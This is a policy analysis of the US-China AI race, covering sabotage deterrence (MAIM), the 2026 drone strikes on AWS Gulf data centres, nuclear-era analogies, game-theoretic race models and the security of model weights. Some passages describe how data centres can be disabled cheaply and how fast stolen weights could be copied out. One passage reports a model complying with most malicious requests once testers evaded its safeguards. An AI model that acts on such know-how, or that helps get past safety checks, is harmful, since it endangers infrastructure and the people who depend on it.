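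Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even when it fails to stop a race. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. It may also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as recursion. If it ignores repeated warnings and fortifies its sites, its rivals learn that it is determined. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is a weaker claim than saying that no state would dare to seek dominance.

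A delay can also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Iran needed only a few bombs to change its position, whether it got them in 2027 or 2029. A lead in AI depends on timing. Lohn found that Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, so an attack that delayed the leader by six months could remove the lead. The rival would have to repeat the attack for as long as the leader kept rebuilding.

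### Drones hit data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud company, AWS. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

AWS said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. About 60 AWS services in the region failed or slowed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps had outages.

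Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and linked it to the site's role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American armed forces use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. But Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that AWS would not comment on the claim and that it is not publicly known whether the attacks affected any military computing.

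The attacks confirmed that data centres are soft targets. Their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, and much of their essential equipment stands outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Financial Times that an attacker could take a site offline by knocking out some of its chillers. The same cooling equipment lets analysts find data centres in satellite pictures.

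The strikes did lasting damage. In September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, each a separate group of data centres. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. In March AWS had reported damage to only one facility there.

Yet the wider effect was small. In *Iran's revenge*, Kelvin Chan (2026) contrasts the local disruption with earlier AWS software faults that caused failures around the world. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, which those with copies elsewhere could do.

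An AI developer could likewise keep copies of its models elsewhere, but it would lose the chips at any site that was destroyed. The size of that loss depends on how concentrated the chips are. Colossus 2 has about 4% of the compute that Berg and Ho imagine for a national project. An attacker would have to destroy about 12 sites of that size to halve the project's compute, but only one site if the government had put all the chips in the same place.

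The Gulf attacks are weak evidence about MAIM. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had less reason to fear escalation, and it hit commercial sites in smaller neighbouring countries. Nobody has tested whether a government at peace would attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

### Hardened and scattered sites

The obvious response to such attacks is to build stronger sites or more of them. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Fordow was so well protected inside a mountain that Israel needed the United States to attack it with bombs that no other country had.

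Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there are already too many targets. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that protection against attack would take so much time and money that it would hardly be practical for a state trying to win a race. Delaney makes a similar point and adds that an attacker might not need to destroy anything. If China merely claimed to have planted malicious code in an American model, the US government might hesitate to trust that model with military work.

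The two sides also disagree about whether protecting AI projects from attack is good for peace. During the Cold War, each superpower kept enough weapons safe to strike back after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Mazarr says MAIM reverses this logic because it needs each side's projects to stay exposed. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, then disperse and protect it so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller also favour making AI systems more resilient.

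Supporters of MAIM reply that a protected project could reach a decisive advantage and nobody would be able to stop it. Both arguments are sound, but they rest on different predictions about AI. If AI gives its owner gradual and uneven gains, as Mazarr expects, a well-protected project threatens nobody's survival, and protection removes a temptation to attack. If AI could suddenly disarm a rival, that rival might attack before the protections were finished.

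### The risk of retaliation

A government that can damage a rival's programme may still decide that the rival's response would be too dangerous. US officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered stopping China's first atomic bomb with air strikes, sabotage by agents from Taiwan or joint action with the Soviet Union, whose leaders showed no interest. A State Department study in April 1964 estimated that an attack would shut down China's facilities for perhaps four to five years at best. It concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of attacking. In September, Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

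In August 1964 American analysts identified China's test site at Lop Nur from satellite photographs and said it could be ready in about two months. But they thought China would not have enough material for a bomb until later, because they did not realise how much enriched uranium it was already making. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of nuclear war would also restrain attacks on AI. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, which could include a cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

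Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because the attacker acts to stop a project, not to avenge an earlier blow. This does not address the critics' worry that the victim will retaliate. The ladder is a better answer, since an attacker could begin with sabotage that the victim may never trace, or may prefer to ignore as Syria did.

Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down:

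0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

So he thinks there is about a one in four chance that events would follow MAIM's forecast. His numbers also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and Washington would refuse to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are right, the dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the one MAIM's supporters want.

### When would sabotage pay?

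A simple calculation brings these considerations together. Suppose a government believes there is a probability *q* that a rival's programme will give the rival dominance, which would cost the government 100. Sabotage would prevent half of that expected loss. It costs 2 in exposure, because the rival learns about the government's spies and methods, and there is a 10% chance that it leads to an escalation costing 200. Sabotage pays if:

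0.5 × 100 × q > 2 + 0.1 × 200

That simplifies to 50*q* > 22, so the government should act only if *q* is above 0.44.

If the rival scattered its sites and sabotage prevented only a quarter of the loss, *q* would have to exceed 0.88 for sabotage to be worthwhile. If sabotage prevented less than 22% of the loss, it would never be worthwhile, even if the government were certain that the rival would win. A quiet cyberattack with a 2% chance of escalation would be worthwhile if *q* exceeded 0.12, provided it worked equally well, which is why the lower steps of the ladder are tempting. A threat of retaliation that raised the chance of escalation to 24% would rule out sabotage at any value of *q*.

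Information changes the decision by changing *q*. Suppose the government has a source that sometimes reports that the rival is close to dominance. A weak source raises this alarm in 60% of cases where the danger is real and 40% of cases where it is not. For a good source the rates are 80% and 20%, and a perfect source is never wrong. The table applies Bayes' rule to two governments, one starting with *q* at 0.3 and the other at 0.5.

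| Starting *q* | Source | Chance of an attack | Share of attacks that are false alarms | Government's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0% | – | 30 |
| 0.3 | Weak | 0% | – | 30 |
| 0.3 | Good | 38% | 37% | 26 |
| 0.3 | Perfect | 30% | 0% | 22 |
| 0.5 | None | 100% | 50% | 47 |
| 0.5 | Weak | 50% | 40% | 46 |
| 0.5 | Good | 50% | 20% | 41 |
| 0.5 | Perfect | 50% | 0% | 36 |

Better information never makes the government worse off in this example, but its effect on the rival depends on how suspicious the government is to begin with. Without more information, the more suspicious government would attack, and any of the three sources halves the chance that it does. The less suspicious government would leave the rival alone without more information, but a good source gives it a reason to attack in 38% of cases. More than a third of those attacks would hit a programme that was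 never going to achieve dominance.

### Attacks on mere suspicion

So far we have treated *q* as a fact that spies try to discover. But a rival chooses whether to start a programme, and its choice depends on how likely it is to get caught. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a state can see every military investment its rival makes, there is no war. The rival knows that a programme large enough to shift the balance of power would bring an attack, so it does not start one. If the rival might escape notice, it may try to finish a programme before the other state discovers it. The other state knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

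In a simplified version of their argument, a weaker state can build a secret programme for 10, and the finished programme is worth 60 to it. The weaker state would lose 40 in an attack, which would also destroy any programme it had. The stronger state attacks whenever it detects a programme.

If detection is certain, building leads to a loss of 50, so the weaker state does not build and there is no war. If the chance of detection is only 40%, and the stronger state never attacks without evidence, building is worth:

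0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10

The weaker state is now tempted to build, so the stronger state can no longer take a lack of evidence as reassurance. But if the stronger state always attacked, the weaker state would have no reason to build, and the attacks would be pointless. As a result, the weaker state sometimes builds and the stronger state sometimes attacks on suspicion. With these numbers, the stronger state attacks half the time when it has no evidence, and three-quarters of the time if the chance of detection falls to 20%. If the chance is 50% or more, it never attacks without evidence, because the weaker state no longer gains from building.

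Many of these attacks hit states that have no programme. The stronger state is willing to attack once the probability of a hidden programme, multiplied by the harm the programme would do, equals the harm a war would do. If a war would do a fifth as much harm as the programme, the stronger state is willing to attack at a probability of 20%, and at that threshold four out of five attacks made without evidence hit a state with no programme. If a war would do only a twentieth as much harm, 19 out of 20 do. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion in their full model, finding that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

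Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Washington feared that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, so it had some reason to distrust a lack of evidence. President Bush said in October 2002 that America "cannot wait for the final proof". UN inspectors returned to Iraq the next month and by March had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had deliberately left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran.

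The Iraq war fits the theory well in that Iraq could not prove it had no weapons of mass destruction, and American leaders expected a quick and cheap victory. It fits less well in that a government judging the evidence calmly should have given more weight to months of inspections that found none. American officials also had other aims, including a change of regime, so uncertainty about the weapons made the war possible but was probably not its only cause.

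Applied to AI, the theory implies that rivals can credibly threaten to attack if a state builds the main sites of a frontier programme, because the state could hardly hide them. But it can hide how close its models are to a dangerous level and what it intends to do with them. A rival could therefore have clear pictures of every data centre and still be in Washington's position in 2002. Its suspicion would be about what was running on the chips, and inspectors could not remove that suspicion by counting buildings.

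### Fear of a first strike

All the attacks so far are preventive. Fear that the rival will attack first can add a preemptive motive. Suppose, in the sabotage example, that there is a 20% chance of an imminent attack costing 40, and that sabotage would prevent it. This adds 8 to the benefits:

50q + 0.2 × 40 > 22, so q > 0.28

If the chance of an imminent attack rose to 55%, sabotage would pay even if the rival's programme had no prospect of success.

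The rival can do the same calculation. When it sees preparations for sabotage, it becomes more likely to attack first, which gives the other government still more reason to attack first itself. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The RAND critics fear that MAIM would create it, as each side watched the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". They call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block all later attacks, so its rivals would feel pressure to act early.

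Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to mistaken attacks, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers already have reason to prepare attacks on them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed steps and regular talks would make those preparations less dangerous. That is plausible for talks, which require little from either side, but less convincing for a policy of keeping data centres exposed, because easy targets are tempting to attack in a crisis.

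However, the preemptive motive applies only if striking first would prevent the expected attack, and destroying a data centre does not disable missiles, submarines or bombers. The motive is strongest when the AI itself would carry out the attack, for instance by running a huge cyberattack from the data centre's chips.

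## Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Besides attacking, a government that learns how far a rival has got may cut back on safety testing to stay ahead, or take more care because it sees that it has time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can make a race more dangerous, although it might be expected to calm one, since governments would stop racing against competitors that don't exist.

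### Trading safety for speed

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

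If the winning team's AI works, that team gets 1 and the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5:

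s = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. It goes no higher because the laggard would then gain by overtaking. When the leader is at 0.4, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Losing gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could win with 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing, so it would overtake. The leader can choose full safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least 0.5. With a lead of 0.05, the chance of disaster is 90%.

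### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability (private information). In the third, every team knows every team's capability (public information).

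The table applies their formulas to two teams and averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. A µ of 2 means that the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| Enmity | µ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
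| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams have no information about capabilities. Teams that don't know their own strength all choose the same safety level, so their scores are as far apart as their capabilities. Once each team knows its own strength, the stronger ones give up part of their advantage to be safer, which narrows the gaps between scores. With enmity of 0.5, the gaps shrink to a third of their original size. A small cut in safety then adds three times as much to a team's chance of winning as it did before, which tempts even strong teams to make it.

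If teams that know their own position also learn their rival's, the risk can rise or fall. With private information, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. With public information, a disaster is likely if the teams are close, however strong they are. If µ is 10 and enmity is 0.5, the winner cuts safety in about 2% of races with private information and about 10% with public information. But when capability matters less, weak winners are common and public information can be safer, as in the table's first row. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that more information means more danger. This holds when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing something, but only sometimes when they go from private to public information.

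The number of teams also affects the risk. With public information and both enmity and µ set to 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. This is a point in favour of merging rival companies into one national project, provided the merger does not bring in new foreign competitors or make existing ones more hostile.

### Races that depend partly on luck

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on the race's decisiveness, *m*:

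chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Public information makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. But this advantage of private information disappears if luck plays no part in the race, when the older formulas give a 49% risk in both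 cases.

Races may become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AI follows the same course, openness about progress would help most in the early years and could become dangerous near the end, when governments would most want to know where their rivals stood.

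The model also covers races in which the loser tests its technology too. This makes a disaster more likely, partly because losers tend to be less careful and partly because each state benefits less from its own caution.

### What the results depend on

Both models assume that safety work always slows development. If it also made AI more useful or reliable, a state in a close race would have less reason to cut it. The models also assume that there is a single prize, that a disaster hurts everyone equally, and that states cannot attack each other. If AI brings gradual gains instead of one decisive victory, states have less to lose by falling behind, which in these models means lower enmity and more safety.

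States in these models cannot bluff, and they choose only once. Secrecy looks worse when rivals can agree to slow down and then watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. It finds that a longer delay makes breaking an agreement to slow down more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

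Information about safety can reveal progress. If a laboratory warns others about a dangerous capability, a competitor may infer that the laboratory has reached it and speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident on balance if the laboratory gives them only to avoid the accident. If outsiders also reward the laboratory for warnings, this net reduction is no longer guaranteed.

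Real people may not behave like the states in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more immediate reward, but it added to a risk to the participant that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, early habits and the opponent's behaviour all encouraged unsafe choices, and participants' appetite for risk could not alone explain those choices. This supports the idea that beliefs about position affect safety, though the participants risked only their own rewards, and government decisions involve many more people.

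### The race against a German bomb

American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as capable and well informed as his own colleagues. Those scientists did know of the same possibilities, but at about that time Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort to prioritise.

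The United States sped up, as the private-information case predicts for a state that believes it is weak. Its scientists did worry about safety. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed this was very unlikely. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany.

That explanation works better for 1942 than for 1945. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. The British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the industrial plants a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Groves replied that the Americans could not accept this as final until someone had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material. In November, documents and laboratories captured in Strasbourg convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific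 head of the American mission investigating the project, that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. This was eight months before the first American test, as Goudsmit wrote in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

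So the information arrived in time to change the programme, but by then the programme had other purposes. Neither race model allows for a change of purpose, because both fix the prize from the start. Germany had surrendered before the first test in July 1945, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain whatever risks the Americans took then.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States with a nuclear warhead. Official estimates in 1957 suggested that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, reports that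 the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

Spy planes and then satellites showed that the United States was ahead in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had reached this conclusion by February or March 1961. That September, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented and said there were about 50. Historians at a panel published as the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* put the true number at four.

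Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case in which secrecy made a race more dangerous. The United States thought it was well behind and rushed to catch up. They argue that Moscow might have discouraged the American build-up by proving it was as strong as it claimed. But it was not that strong, and honest disclosure would have revealed its weakness at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American attack.

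Even after learning the Soviet Union's true position, the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In December 1963 President Johnson's budget director, Gordon, had calculations showing that under expected conditions the country could deter an attack without any Minutemen. Yet his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* proposed only a relatively small reduction from the 950 already approved. The historian Tim Naftali told a John F. Kennedy Presidential Library panel that Kennedy had asked Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, why they needed so many. The answer was political, and also reflected a fear that the Soviets might begin a huge programme the next day. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) defended planning for "a worst plausible case".

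The satellites had ended the argument about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but disagreement continued over how many it would build. The estimate that reported 10 to 25 launchers also forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250.

Publishing the truth may also have made the Soviet Union more dangerous. In October 1961 Gilpatric announced that the United States was ahead, partly to reassure its allies. Naftali thinks this frightened Khrushchev into putting pressure on the United States around the world, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. He notes that the Kennedys could have told Khrushchev privately that they knew he was bluffing. In the race models, a state that learns it is far behind usually becomes less dangerous, because it has little hope of winning. But Khrushchev had been relying on the bluff to protect a weak country, and once it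 failed he looked for another way to deter an attack.

### Which of these does the US-China race resemble?

The United States and China can each see roughly where the other stands, at least in released AI models. Chinese models trail the leading American ones by around half a year, which is close enough for an American developer to fear losing its place. Emery-Xu and colleagues would class this with the space race. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States revived a delayed satellite project, failed in a rushed test that December and succeeded in January.

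Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues that a close race lowers safety. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, it says, companies will feel pressure to release AI models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, which it says could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, much as the Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles. This interest is a reason to check its evidence, though its reasoning about close races agrees with the public-information case.

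Evidence of Chinese reactions to American progress is thinner. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the release of Mythos to selected organisations, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind because they lack chips. Anthropic selected these remarks to support its case for export controls, and although they show alarm among analysts and executives, they do not show that Beijing has decided to race.

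After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government limited imports of them to help its domestic chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government that believed it was months from losing a decisive race would probably have let the chips in. But the limits could also be part of a longer race in which China wants to stop depending on American suppliers.

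In this respect the American situation is closer to that of 1942. The United States knows that China has talented researchers and good AI models, as Compton knew that Germany had excellent physicists, but it does not know whether the Chinese government has decided to seek superintelligence. The comparison is limited, because German physicists were nowhere near a bomb, while Chinese developers are close to the American frontier. But both race models assume that everyone is competing for the same prize, and knowing a rival's position does not establish that.

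If China is in the same race, its developers' safety practices matter even if they lose. Anthropic cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. It also says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Weaker safeguards are what the race models predict for a laggard, but Chinese laboratories could have them for other reasons, such as smaller budgets or different rules. Because many of these laboratories release their AI models for anyone to download, a disaster could happen before anyone wins the race.

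The formula for a two-team race also shows a weakness in the plan to lengthen the American lead. In the earlier example, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 if enmity stays at 0.5. But if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled enmity to 1, the safety level would still be 0.4. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If so, efforts to lengthen the lead would undo some of the safety it is meant to provide.

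## When does a government gain from secrecy?

Governments can choose much of what they reveal, and many would like to hide one part of an AI programme while advertising another. The race models don't cover this partial secrecy, because in them rivals either know a state's strength or do not.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to show

A government may hide a programme because rivals cannot easily sabotage a site they have not found, recruit staff they cannot identify or copy a method they have never heard of. It may also want to avoid opposition at home, as Groves did when he kept the Manhattan Project from Congress. Information that a government gives its citizens also reaches foreigners. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, want AI sites far from towns partly because municipal records and freedom-of-information requests could expose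 security details (*America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025).

But a programme deters only those rivals who know about it, and revealing it may calm rivals who fear something worse than the truth. A programme also has to attract engineers and money. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US federal government's discretionary budget. They doubt that the government could pay for a whole superintelligence project, and suggest offering private investors a share of the profits. Those investors would want details of the project before putting money into it.

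### What can a rival do once it knows?

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long distinguish ordinary weapons from "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy understands them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but in the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines only while Moscow did not know how it did so. After a spy ring revealed the method, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of that ability.

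A state with such a capability has three unsatisfactory options. If it says nothing, the capability deters nobody. If it makes a claim without proof, rivals may not believe it. If it demonstrates the capability, rivals learn what they have to defend against.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) finds that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it with something else that does the same job, and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

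A government has more reason to keep a capability secret when the capability is unusual and a rival could easily counter it, as two cases from the 1980s illustrate. East German intelligence sources described an American programme called Canopy Wing, which was meant to disrupt Soviet military command. The programme was unusual and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited, so the United States had strong reason to keep it secret. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. This disclosure risked less because the United States had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it slow and expensive to change their communications.

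A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and apparently fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that revealing a capability but hiding the technology behind it is often the best choice, because the state gets the political benefit without giving up the technical advantage.

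AI could reduce the need for secrecy, as cyberweapons show. Like Canopy Wing, a cyberweapon that depends on one unknown flaw in a rival's software has to stay secret, because the rival can repair the flaw once it learns of it. But if an AI model keeps finding new flaws, its owner can demonstrate a few of them and still have others.

### A site, a method and a set of weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The table applies Green and Long's two conditions to what a rival might learn about an AI programme.

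| What the rival learns | What it can do with the knowledge | How the owner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Where a site is and how big | Watch it or plan an attack | Guard it, or build others |
| A site's layout and suppliers | Find a cheap way to disable or bug it | Replace parts or rebuild, slowly |
| A training method | Use it on its own chips | Find a better method |
| The weights | Run and adapt the model at once | Train a better model |
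| What a model can do, but not how | Judge progress, and perhaps speed up | No technical loss to recover from |

A government loses little by admitting it has a large site, because a capable rival would find it anyway. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that the United States could not hide the energy footprint of a superintelligence project. The details of a site are more sensitive. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth $2 billion. The site's security chief thought repairs would take six months to a year.

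Methods are easier to hide than buildings and easier to steal once a spy is inside. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Parshall assumes, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of ordinary progress:

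ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Stealing the weights takes longer than a ten-minute conversation, but not much longer if nobody limits the connection. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, estimate that such files are terabytes in size. At a billion bits per second, one terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to a million bits per second, it takes three months, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing.

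Harris and Harris say that when a rival steals the weights, the owner's lead in pretraining "instantly goes to zero". The owner can still run more copies than the rival if it has more chips. Using a model also exposes it to theft. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody has a reliable way to put a model online and be sure that outsiders cannot extract its weights.

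A state might show its buildings and hide its methods, because the buildings are visible anyway and impress rivals, investors and recruits, while a rival that knows a method can copy it immediately. A developer can also publish a model's results and keep the training method secret, as OpenAI did with its mathematical proofs. Stealth aircraft worked politically in much the same way.

Some strategists would go further and use disclosure to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing part of a capability so that competitors waste money defending against something they only half understand. This may make sense for a radar or a missile, but it is riskier for AI. A rival that overestimates the programme may decide to race or attack, much as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles encouraged an American build-up.

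### What strong secrecy would take

The usual scale for rating the security of AI model weights has five levels and was published in 2024 by a RAND team that Nevo led. The lowest level is meant to stop amateur hackers, and the highest, SL5, is meant to stop the best state intelligence services, which may assign more than a thousand people to an operation lasting years. Nevo thinks an AI Manhattan Project would need SL5.

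Such a project would first have to vet its staff. Harris and Harris describe detailed questions about relatives and past travel, constant monitoring of communications, and inspections of personal phones and laptops. Tschirhart and Stockton add that an ordinary government background check can take months or years. By some counts, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and the project might never clear many of them.

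The most sensitive work would also need isolated buildings with armed guards and computers with no outside connection. Guards and fences can't stop electronic equipment from leaking information through radio waves, sound and power use. Harris and Harris saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. Builders have to plan defences from the start, such as metal shielding and wide gaps between the servers and the outer walls.

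Trusted hardware is probably the hardest requirement. Each server has a small controller that monitors its temperature and power and runs even when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these controllers, so a spy who tampered with them could reach a large share of the world's AI servers. Many transformers and other electrical parts come from China, and some have no other supplier. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final assembly.

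All this would take years. An expert who works with leading laboratories estimated that even SL4, the next level down, would take at least 18 months to two years and require a "massive investment". SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings, since several teams have studied converting existing ones and their preliminary conclusion is that it cannot be done.

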